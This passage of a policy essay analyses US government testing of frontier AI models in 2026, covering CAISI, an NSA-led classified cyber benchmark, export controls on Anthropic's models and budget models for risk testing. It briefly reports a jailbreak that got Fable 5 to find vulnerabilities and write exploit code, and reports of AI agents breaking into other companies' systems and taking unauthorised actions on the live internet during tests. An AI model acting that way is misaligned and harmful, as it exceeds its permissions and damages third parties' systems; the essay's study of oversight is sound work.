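The accord also encourages the companies to meet and set safety standards, which some of them were already planning to do. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. They would take part voluntarily at first, but later they would have to take part to sell in the United States.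 The leading laboratories would fund the body, but its board would include independent experts, as Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei instead wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would start by early 2027 and operate without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had yet set out its enforcement powers, and that the companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight. That plan failed when a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that the draft stalled after Meta's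 Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Both later signed the voluntary accord.

This sequence comes closer than any other recent event in AI policy to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for corrosive capture. An accord without federal oversight replaced a draft order that included it, and two powerful executives had openly opposed the draft. But the industry was divided, since three of the companies most affected had asked for federal oversight. Trump also had his own objections to regulation, and it is unclear how much the executives added to them. People also disagree about the first part of the test, which concerns the public interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central government regulator would itself be open to capture, both by AI companies and by professions that AI threatens. On that view,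 dropping the draft order could have served the public.

The planned authority could also produce the older kind of capture. Its founders would help define which models count as frontier models and what tests they must pass, and some people in the industry fear that this would shut out developers of open models. The new body would at first lack FINRA's defences against such problems, which are its thousands of members and the requirement that its board have more public governors than industry ones. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but argues from the history of finance that it can't replace public oversight.

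### Why testers can't avoid the developers

Testing a frontier model well requires both access to the model and the developer's help. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it would be hard to force the company's engineers to be helpful. Reliance on developers is therefore a drawback of any frontier model testing, whether the programme began as commercial measurement or as risk testing.

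Being useful to developers can also bring better access. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In the inequality above, such help raises $b$. If $b$ doubles from 2 to 4, the developer will accept a 10% chance of a damaging finding instead of 5%. The access developers have given CAISI so far suggests that this approach works as long as they are willing to cooperate.

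A developer can easily accept a report of a security flaw, though, because the flaw can be fixed quickly and both sides want it fixed. A finding that a model could help someone make a weapon might delay a release for months, and the OpenAI case doesn't show how a developer would respond to that.

Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom formerly advised the NSA and NIST on AI, propose a way to accept the companies' help without giving them control. The companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but funding for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean would come only from outside the industry. This would protect the definitions well but do less to ease testers' fear of losing access, since the companies could still refuse to submit their models.

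### Federally funded centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) offers a more specific safeguard for the classified process that the June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity set up to measure models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

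The plan would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors of the evaluations, but government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres, often run by universities or non-profits, do long-term research for a government sponsor. The plan names four candidates: a MITRE security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

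The plan makes assessors less dependent on developers' money than the accord does. The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres don't rely on income from the developers they would assess. They also have secure buildings and technical staff, and already work with the agencies involved. The federation therefore considers the extra time and cost manageable. That may be optimistic, because even with contracts and buildings in place, the right specialists may not have time to spare.

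A centre that is independent of developers can still have other conflicts of interest. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre that depends on the department for money would be checking the work of one of its funder's own agencies. Congress could reduce this conflict by funding the assessments separately and letting the centres report to it directly.

The plan also covers only cyber abilities. Extending it to biology and chemistry should be feasible, since most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are federally funded centres too, and CAISI's testing taskforce already includes several of them. But access would remain voluntary under the June order, so a developer could still avoid even a fully independent assessor. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December, would change that by requiring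 developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

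## What happened when the US government wanted risk tests in 2026?

In April 2026, US officials were alarmed by a new AI model and suddenly needed to know how much damage it could do to the world's computer networks. This led to the classified testing process that the Federation of American Scientists wants outsiders to check. The government already had CAISI, a testing centre with a partly commercial mandate and more than two years of history. This episode comes closest to a direct test of the transfer argument, although it was mostly about cyberattacks, not other routes to mass harm.

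### From the Mythos alarm to the May agreements

Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from general release that month, citing the model's ability to find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. It gave a limited group of companies and organisations access so that they could look for weaknesses first. Few government agencies had the model. CAISI and the NSA, which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, had it by 28 April, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, did not have it.

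CAISI's early access counts in favour of the transfer argument, since its agreement with Anthropic dated from 2024. But a standing agreement on measurement was evidently not the only way to get a model quickly. The NSA also had the model by then, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

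CAISI was also changing directors. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, lost the job after four days. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna relayed a common belief that Burns lost it because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic (Khanna, 2026). On 23 April a Commerce Department spokesman said Chris Fall would be the next director, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

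On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still in force in updated form, so CAISI now had agreements with five leading developers. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and that testers from other agencies could take part.

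CAISI was soon told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on an executive order, a source told Axios for *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*. By then, officials were arguing over who should do the testing. Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, according to a Washington Post report cited by Defense One (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted the spy agencies to have early access but thought Commerce should also have a role, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

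### Who got which job in Executive Order 14409

An early draft of Executive Order 14409 asked developers to give the government access 90 days before release. President Trump withdrew the draft at the last moment, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that it would slow American companies in their race with China. Trump signed the order on 2 June with a window of up to 30 days.

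Axios reported that the order gave CAISI no role. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supports that only in part:

| Task | Who leads | Part for NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models above the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
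| Decide which models are above it | The NSA's director | None named |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | None named |

The order doesn't name CAISI. But for the first two tasks, the lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary "through the Director of" NIST, CAISI's parent agency. NIST could use these consultations to offer CAISI's methods, but it could not require the lead agencies to adopt them. For the third task, the order lists several officials whom the NSA's director should consult, none of them from Commerce.

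The lead agencies had good reasons to want help, as they had 60 days and no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order left the resources and roles for building the benchmark unclear. CISA had lost about a third of its staff since 2025, according to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a set of comments on the order by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

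One of those researchers, Daniel Remler, called it "a mystery" that CAISI was not at least a co-lead, given its experience. He also thought putting an intelligence agency in charge could worry allies who were considering American technology. His colleague James Sanders found the secrecy unusual because testers often keep benchmark questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks. Sanders also pointed out that the order covers cyber risks but not biological ones, and models that a company plans to release but not those it uses only internally.

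The order also bars using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections but would risk legal and financial retaliation. That risk became real for Anthropic within two weeks of the order.

### The halt to public reports, and the export controls

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources expected CAISI to continue evaluating models internally and with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI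 was already doing.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. On the same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to only a small number of trusted partners. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

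On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and notes that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 for a while. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

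CAISI did have a part in ending the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Nobody has published how much CAISI's opinion influenced that decision, but this is the clearest public example of the government calling on CAISI's staff during the crisis.

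Because of the publishing halt, the public learned CAISI's conclusions about Fable 5 from the company that makes it.

The dispute also showed that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. If so, the government had restricted a model over something people could already do with other products. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and a neutral scale would have helped officials check it. The company is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easy it is to discover.

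Such a scale would help companies decide which flaws to fix first and officials decide whether to step in. This supports the second step of the transfer argument, that commercial and risk testers need some of the same things. But government-funded commercial measurement had not produced such a scale by June.

On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that American companies use CAISI's research, for example to avoid insecure Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. He also praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask Cairncross and Kratsios to take the cyber benchmark away from it.

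Budd defends CAISI mostly for its value to industry and to competition with China. This roughly fits the transfer argument's account of the politics. A risk tester gained a defender in the president's own party because it was commercially useful, and Budd might have said less for a body devoted only to safety. It is unclear whether the letter changed anything.

### CAISI and the NSA since July

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*), but Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI. The order left out CAISI but required its lead agencies to consult NIST's director, who was now also running CAISI.

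CAISI had not completely stopped publishing reports. Its July assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, are public, and the UK's AI Security Institute co-authored the second. Anyone can download those models, so the reports revealed nothing that an American developer had shared in confidence. The pause seems to have applied mainly to American models. Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship in these models, which Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to study.

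On 3 August, two days after the order's deadline, a White House official said that the voluntary cyber tests were ready. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the framework document or a start date either.

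The next day the White House told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported the decision alongside a speech in which Cairncross promoted American open models and argued that any regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. The programme thus excludes the kind of model that CAISI had tested in public the month before. CAISI is still an obvious place for the government to find out what open-weight models can do.

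Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". He did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* noted that his remarks didn't show that the programme was fully running.

The NSA and CAISI worked together openly in October. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute then reported that, in its own tests, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. On 20 October the two American agencies, with CISA and others, issued the ten practices for handling such incidents during training and testing. NSA (2026) lists its own Super Intelligence Security Center first among the contributors and CAISI second. In November CAISI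 published its draft guidance on uplift studies, so its work on methods continued outside the cyber process.

On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work. He also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Blocking models in this way comes close to preclearance, which the June order does not authorise. VandeHei did not identify the models or the legal basis for holding them back.

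### Scoring the four assets

| Asset | Was it there in April? | Did the government use it? | Did the government bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Yes: CAISI, and a taskforce linking it to other agencies | Partly: safeguard tests in June, joint guidance in October | Yes, for the lead on cyber tests |
| Staff | Yes, but with three heads in four months | Yes, in CAISI's own tests; no public record of staff lent to the NSA's process | Probably, since the NSA has its own specialists |
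| Test tools | Yes: hacking tasks, a test harness and a scale of cyber ability | Yes, by CAISI; unknown for the classified benchmark | Unknown |
| Legal authority | Only to spend money and receive models by agreement | The agreements, yes | The power to restrict a model came from export law |

The results are most mixed for the institution. CAISI had the standing agreements and routines that are supposed to make an established body valuable, and the encryption reports show that developers continued to deal with it after the order. But it did not get charge of the task the president considered most urgent.

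CAISI's main staffing problem was its leadership. It had people who could test a frontier model's defences within days or weeks, but Burns, Fall and Raman each took charge between April and July. A centre that is losing its director is badly placed to argue for a larger role. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the technical ability and personnel to try to break the top models. That claim is hard to reconcile with CAISI's 40 evaluations if it covers AI testing in general, though it may well be true of codebreaking.

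There is some evidence that CAISI's testers were finding less than their British counterparts. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found but none that CAISI found. But developers choose what to list, and CAISI may have given them findings that they could not publish.

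The tools are the hardest to score because the new benchmark is classified, and CAISI's methods could make up most of it or none of it. Some evidence suggests at least some contact. The lead agencies had to consult NIST. Anthropic lists CAISI among the offices it dealt with over ten weeks as the government developed the order's approach. The NSA was already a member of the taskforce that CAISI chairs, so its specialists had a chance to see CAISI's tests from the inside. None of this is evidence that anyone copied a task from one benchmark to the other.

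The evidence is clearest on legal authority. The voluntary agreements worked as designed and gave CAISI models to test. But when the government wanted to stop a model, it used export control law, a long-standing power unrelated to measurement. CAISI tested the result but, as far as the public record shows, had no say in the original decision.

### Three readings of the year

On an optimistic reading, the argument succeeded because CAISI saved time, which is all that the middle version of the argument claims. CAISI had Mythos Preview by late April, more than three months before the White House finished its new framework. It had terms with five developers by early May, and in June it could test a disputed set of safeguards in under three weeks. A government starting from nothing would have had to find testers, buy computers and negotiate confidentiality during a crisis. Anthropic also says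 its promises to give the government early access, staff and computing power build on "nearly two years" of earlier collaboration.

Most of the time saved went into CAISI's own tests, which weakens the case that commercial measurement shortened the path to the process the president asked for. That case needs evidence that the NSA, Treasury and CISA finished sooner because of CAISI. They finished in about two months, but the NSA's resources may explain that better than CAISI's work does.

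A pessimist can answer that the argument failed when the government wanted risk tests. The government had a working testing centre but gave the job to a security agency. It then stopped the centre from publishing and let its second director go after three months. If officials see a testing centre as industry's point of contact, they may not trust it with their most sensitive tests, however good its staff are. The third step of the argument, that governments can redirect the assets in time, would then be false for political reasons, even if the first two steps are true.

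But the government may have chosen a security agency for reasons other than the quality of CAISI's work. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were already discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI for federal, state and local government, and one person familiar with the plan said it predated the Mythos release. The officials who complained that the order duplicated CAISI's work evidently thought the centre could do the job. The Wall Street Journal's sources described a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross in a contest inside the administration. CAISI might have lost that contest even with more funding.

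There was also a practical case for using the NSA. Judging whether a model is dangerous may require knowing which secret weaknesses exist in important systems, and the NSA knows far more about those than NIST does. The order's scope fits this explanation, because it covers cyber abilities but not biology or chemistry. No security agency has publicly replaced CAISI on those two subjects, so we can learn little from 2026 about whether the government would bypass it there.

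The third reading is that the case hardly tests the argument, because CAISI began as a safety institute and did not gain its ability to test for risk through commercial work. Its taskforce and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. Its commercial mandate was only ten months old when Mythos appeared, and it ran security evaluations throughout. Its more commercial projects in early 2026 included help with federal purchasing and an initiative to help AI agents work with one another. There is no public sign that either contributed to the tests of Mythos or Fable.

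That objection is right about where the capacity came from, so the events of 2026 don't simply prove the argument. They don't simply disprove it either, because the government can't have bypassed a commercially built risk-testing centre if it never had one.

The events of 2026 offer some evidence on the narrower question of whether a commercial mandate can sustain risk testing. In 2025 many people expected the renamed centre to turn from safety to promoting AI. But it was still testing for cyber and biological risks when the alarm came, and its usefulness to industry gave Budd a reason to defend it. The new mandate may have protected a programme that the administration would otherwise have closed. Or the testing may have survived because national security officials wanted it, in which case the commercial purpose added little.

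The last of the three readings best fits the origins of CAISI's capacity. A mixture of the other two better describes what happened in 2026, when the government used that capacity in some places but put somebody else in charge.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

A fact helps to choose between two readings only if it is more likely under one than the other. Take the October guidance. If CAISI's work really fed the new process, joint guidance with the NSA was quite likely, say 90%. But if the NSA had largely bypassed CAISI, the two might still have co-signed a document about incidents, say with a probability of 60%. The ratio is 1.5, so somebody who started at even odds should move only to

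$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.6} = 60\%.$$

Proof that the classified benchmark includes CAISI's tasks would be much stronger evidence. If such proof had a 70% chance of appearing under the first reading and a 10% chance under the second, the same person would become about 88% confident in the first reading. These probabilities are guesses, but the gap between the two results doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

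The most useful records are therefore dull ones about who did what:

- **The benchmark's sources.** A classified annex could list where each task and tool came from. Congress could ask for a public count without revealing any questions.
- **Staff time.** Records of CAISI employees working on the benchmark between June and August would show whether NIST's consulting role amounted to more than a few meetings.
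- **The reasons for choosing the NSA.** If officials wrote that CAISI lacked clearances or skills, that would support the pessimist. A memo about which department should control the programme would not.
- **The dates of the 40 evaluations, and who carried them out.** If most took place before June 2025, or if the testers all joined for safety work, the third reading becomes stronger. If some came from NIST's commercial programmes and had learned to test there, it becomes weaker.

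Even complete records from Washington in 2026 would not show whether commercial AI measurement alone prepares a government to test for catastrophic risk, because CAISI began as a safety institute. A better test would need two similar governments, one that had funded only commercial AI measurement before its first alarm about catastrophic risk and one that had no testers at all. Researchers could then compare how long each took to produce a risk test that its own security agencies trusted.

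## Would the same money do more if spent on risk testing directly?

Suppose researchers compared two such governments and found that the one with commercial testers had a trusted risk test two years sooner. Commercial measurement would have helped, but it might still have been the wrong purchase. The government could have spent the same money on hiring risk testers from the start, and perhaps had the test ready before the alarm.

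### A comparison with illustrative numbers

Let $B$ be the commercial benefit of commercial measurement, $p$ the chance that a catastrophe threatens, and $L$ the loss if it happens. Let $q$ be the chance that adequate tests exist in time to prevent it. Call this $q_D$ if the government funds risk testing directly and $q_C$ if it funds commercial measurement first. The commercial-first route wins when

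$$B > pL\,(q_D - q_C).$$

With made-up values of $B = 2$, $L = 1{,}000$, $q_D = 0.6$ and $q_C = 0.4$, the right-hand side is $200p$, so commercial-first is better only if $p$ is below 1%. $B$ and $L$ can be in any shared unit, such as billions of dollars.

A test prevents a catastrophe only if somebody acts on the result. If officials act on only half of the alarming results, the gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 2%. Weak legal authority therefore strengthens the case for commercial measurement, because good scores help buyers whether or not the government can block a model.

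The example also assumes that direct funding buys the right tests. A government might spend years on biology tests and then face a model whose main danger is hacking. If that possibility lowers $q_D$ to 0.45, the threshold rises to 4%. General testing skills lose less value when the government guesses the threat wrong, but they are also less directly applicable to any particular risk test.

### Warning time

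A government that funds commercial measurement has to switch its testers over once it decides it needs risk tests, so the result depends on its warning time, meaning the time between that decision and when the catastrophe could happen.

Suppose that $q$ is only 0.1 for a government with no testers at all. Suppose too that a commercial team needs 30 months to become as good as a team that has worked on risk from the start, and that it closes the gap at a steady rate. With $T$ months of warning, up to 30,

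$$q_C = 0.1 + 0.5 \times \frac{T}{30}.$$

The transfer rate $t$, the share of readiness that comes as a by-product, is then simply $T/30$.

| Warning time | Transfer rate | $q_C$ | Commercial-first wins if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | 0.15 | 0.44% |
| 6 months | 20% | 0.20 | 0.5% |
| 18 months | 60% | 0.40 | 1% |
| 24 months | 80% | 0.50 | 2% |
| 27 months | 90% | 0.55 | 4% |
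| 30 months or more | 100% | 0.60 | Any value |

The steady rate is a simplification, because test software carries over much faster than subject knowledge. Even so, the top rows are the relevant ones for an emergency like the one in 2026, when the president's order gave agencies 60 days to build a cyber benchmark.

Suppose an optimist puts $p$ at 0.1% and a pessimist puts it at 10%, but both expect 18 months of warning and agree that 60% transfers. Both expect the commercial route to bring a benefit of 2, but the optimist expects it to add 0.2 in losses and the pessimist expects it to add 20. The pessimist would prefer the commercial route only if the transfer rate were above 96%. The optimist would prefer it even if nothing transferred, because the extra expected losses would still be only 0.5. More research on transfer would therefore probably change neither budget, although it would matter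 a lot to someone who puts $p$ near 1%.

People also disagree about $L$. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might put it at 100,000 instead of 1,000, which would lower the threshold from 1% to 0.01%.

Some of the test questions a government buys early will have leaked or become too easy by the time of the alarm. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the variance of the random noise in a benchmark score is proportional to $1/V^2$, where $V$ is the benchmark's validity. If easy or leaked questions halve the validity, the variance quadruples. Hacking puzzles and commercial tests both have this problem, so it doesn't favour either route, but it is a reason to hire staff and build test software early and buy many of the questions later.

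### If commercial benchmarks speed up AI

Commercial measurement might also make a catastrophe more likely, because good benchmarks give developers targets for improving their AI systems. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists faster AI innovation as one of the aims of CAISI's planned funding increase.

Suppose commercial funding raises the chance of a threatened catastrophe from $p$ to $p + d$. Commercial-first then wins only when

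$$B > pL\,(q_D - q_C) + dL\,(1 - q_C).$$

The new term is the expected loss from the added threats that the tests fail to prevent. With the original numbers, it equals $600d$. If $d$ is 0.1 percentage points, the term is 0.6 and the threshold for $p$ falls from 1% to 0.7%. If $d$ is 0.2 points, the threshold is 0.4%. If $d$ is a third of a point, the term cancels the whole commercial benefit, and commercial-first is the worse choice whatever the value of $p$.

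Faster progress could also shorten the warning. If it cuts the warning from 18 months to 15, $q_C$ falls to 0.35 and the threshold to 0.8%, even when $d$ is zero.

Nobody has measured $d$, but the part that comes from government tests is probably tiny, because the leading developers write their own benchmarks and spend far more on them than NIST does. Risk tests can also speed up progress, since developers can train on a hard set of hacking puzzles. The fair comparison is therefore between the values of $d$ for the two kinds of testing, and for cyber either could be larger.

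### What the United States spends

Real budgets don't clearly separate commercial measurement from risk testing. The joint statement on the fiscal 2026 spending bill, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million for CAISI, the testing centre.

NIST's own figures are slightly higher:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
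|---|---|---|
| All of NIST's AI work | $56 million | $73 million |
| CAISI | $11 million | $27 million |
| AI posts across NIST | 93 | 127 |

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's requested total as $28 million, while *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), the charter for a July hearing, gives $27 million. The higher figure may include an adjustment for inflation.

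About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models. These would cover performance, vulnerabilities and national security threats together, so it is unclear how much of that would go to testing for risk. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of leading models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

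NIST requests 34 new staff, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work. None of the job titles is biologist or chemist, though the two physical scientists could be chemists. The same request would cut NIST's biotechnology programme from $58.4 million to $38 million. That programme is probably the part of NIST with the most relevant expertise for testing biological risks, so the agency could gain AI testers while losing some of the scientists they would want to consult.

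Congress has not settled how much CAISI should receive. Roll Call reported that Representative Obernolte called the $20 million a year in his own bill, H.R. 9363, "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The administration requested $854 million for NIST as a whole. The House appropriations bill would provide about $1.3 billion, according to Gates and Szakal, and the Senate's would provide $1.1 billion, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

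### Two missions in one agency

An agency with both missions may gradually shift its money towards one of them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a mathematical study of workers with several tasks. If an employer can measure one task much better than another and rewards that task, workers put less effort into the other. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, the teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching clear writing.

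Paying more for the measured task makes the problem worse. Holmström and Milgrom therefore found that a fixed wage can be best, even when the employer could measure one of the tasks perfectly. They also found a case for giving the tasks that are easy to measure to some people and the tasks that are hard to measure to others.

CAISI's requested increase comes with the kind of measure they worried about, the number of published test reports on frontier models. With the extra money, NIST expects eight reports in 2027 instead of four, and 12 instead of five from 2029. A year-long laboratory trial and a two-week benchmark run each count as one report. A dangerous finding that CAISI shares only with the developer doesn't count. CAISI's work on Fable 5's safeguards in June, during the pause in its public reports, would have added nothing to the total.

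Commercial reports are easier to count and publish, so Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts that a centre judged this way will neglect the slow, secret part of risk testing. That prediction is weaker for civil servants, because they earn a salary rather than a fee for each report, and the model implies less distortion under fixed pay. CAISI also continued its cyber and biological tests after its mandate became more commercial, which weakens the prediction further.

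The people who decide the centre's future may matter more than its official performance measure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, called the centre "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader. A centre in that position is likely to focus on whatever the White House asks about.

Funding risk testing directly wouldn't remove the problem either. An agency with no commercial duties would still find it easier to count automated hacking tests than to show the value of a biology trial, and it could never count the catastrophes it prevented.

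### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest real example of funding risk testing directly. In April 2023, the UK government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, also called general-purpose models. The announcement mentioned British capability and AI adoption as well as safety, but by autumn the taskforce was concentrating on serious risks. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025.

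| | UK institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | April 2023, as a taskforce | November 2023 |
| Annual money | £66 million, as of 2025 | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, as of 2025 | Some of NIST's 93 AI posts, plus experts on loan |
| First published model tests | May 2024 | November 2024, jointly with the UK |

At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, more than eight times CAISI's maximum for fiscal 2026 and three times the request for 2027. In its first published tests, the UK institute examined five unnamed models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, their ability to act as agents, and how easily users could get past their safeguards.

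The two bodies took about the same time from announcement to first published results, 13 months in Britain and 12 in the United States, so the much larger British budget doesn't seem to have produced results sooner. It may have paid for deeper work, including building the Inspect harness and finding weaknesses in leading models, as developers say the institute did.

But this comparison is poor evidence on whether to fund commercial measurement first. CAISI also began as a safety institute, so neither country had tried the commercial route when they published their first tests. British spending helped the American start too, because the first joint tests drew on British staff and tools. Publication dates are also a rough guide, since the British taskforce had already shown delegates some of its work at the summit in November 2023.

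The two budgets aren't fully comparable either. The British budget includes grants to outside researchers, and the institute has access to public supercomputers that the government funds separately. CAISI's budget leaves out the specialists and equipment it borrows from other agencies. Dividing either budget by the number of tests would therefore give a misleading cost per test.

### Mixed portfolios

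A government doesn't have to choose one route for all the money. Suppose it puts a share $s$ of the budget into risk testing and the rest into commercial measurement. Suppose also that the first money spent on risk does the most good, so that

$$q = 0.4 + 0.2\sqrt{s}.$$

This gives 0.4 when all the money is commercial and 0.6 when none is, as before. With $B$ and $L$ unchanged, the total value to maximise is

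$$2(1 - s) + 1{,}000\,p\,\big(0.4 + 0.2\sqrt{s}\big),$$

and the best share is $s = (50p)^2$, up to a maximum of 1. Someone who puts $p$ at 0.5% should reserve about 6% for risk testing, and someone who puts it at 1% should reserve 25%. From 2% upwards, all the money should go to risk.

When $p$ is 1%, spending everything on either purpose gives the same value, but the 25% reserve gives more. It loses 0.5 of the commercial benefit and gains 1 in prevented losses. People who disagree about $p$ by a factor of two might therefore find it easier to agree on a reserve than on a single purpose.

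The formula overestimates what very small reserves can achieve, because some risk tests have a minimum cost. A biology trial large enough to detect a doubling in novices' success needs about 500 people. At $20 an hour, their time alone would cost about $1.6 million for a trial as long as the one in 2025. A 6% reserve in a $27 million budget would cover that but leave nothing for the laboratory. A 25% reserve, about $6.8 million, would be enough for a trial and some work on other risks.

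Congress could reserve money for catastrophic-risk testing by requiring CAISI to spend "no less than" a certain amount on it, the wording Congress already uses for NIST's AI measurement. It would need to define what counts, because a coding benchmark and a hacking benchmark can run on the same software, and an agency under pressure could relabel ordinary work as risk work. A good definition would list the tests that commercial programmes rarely pay for, such as uplift studies and tests of models without safeguards.

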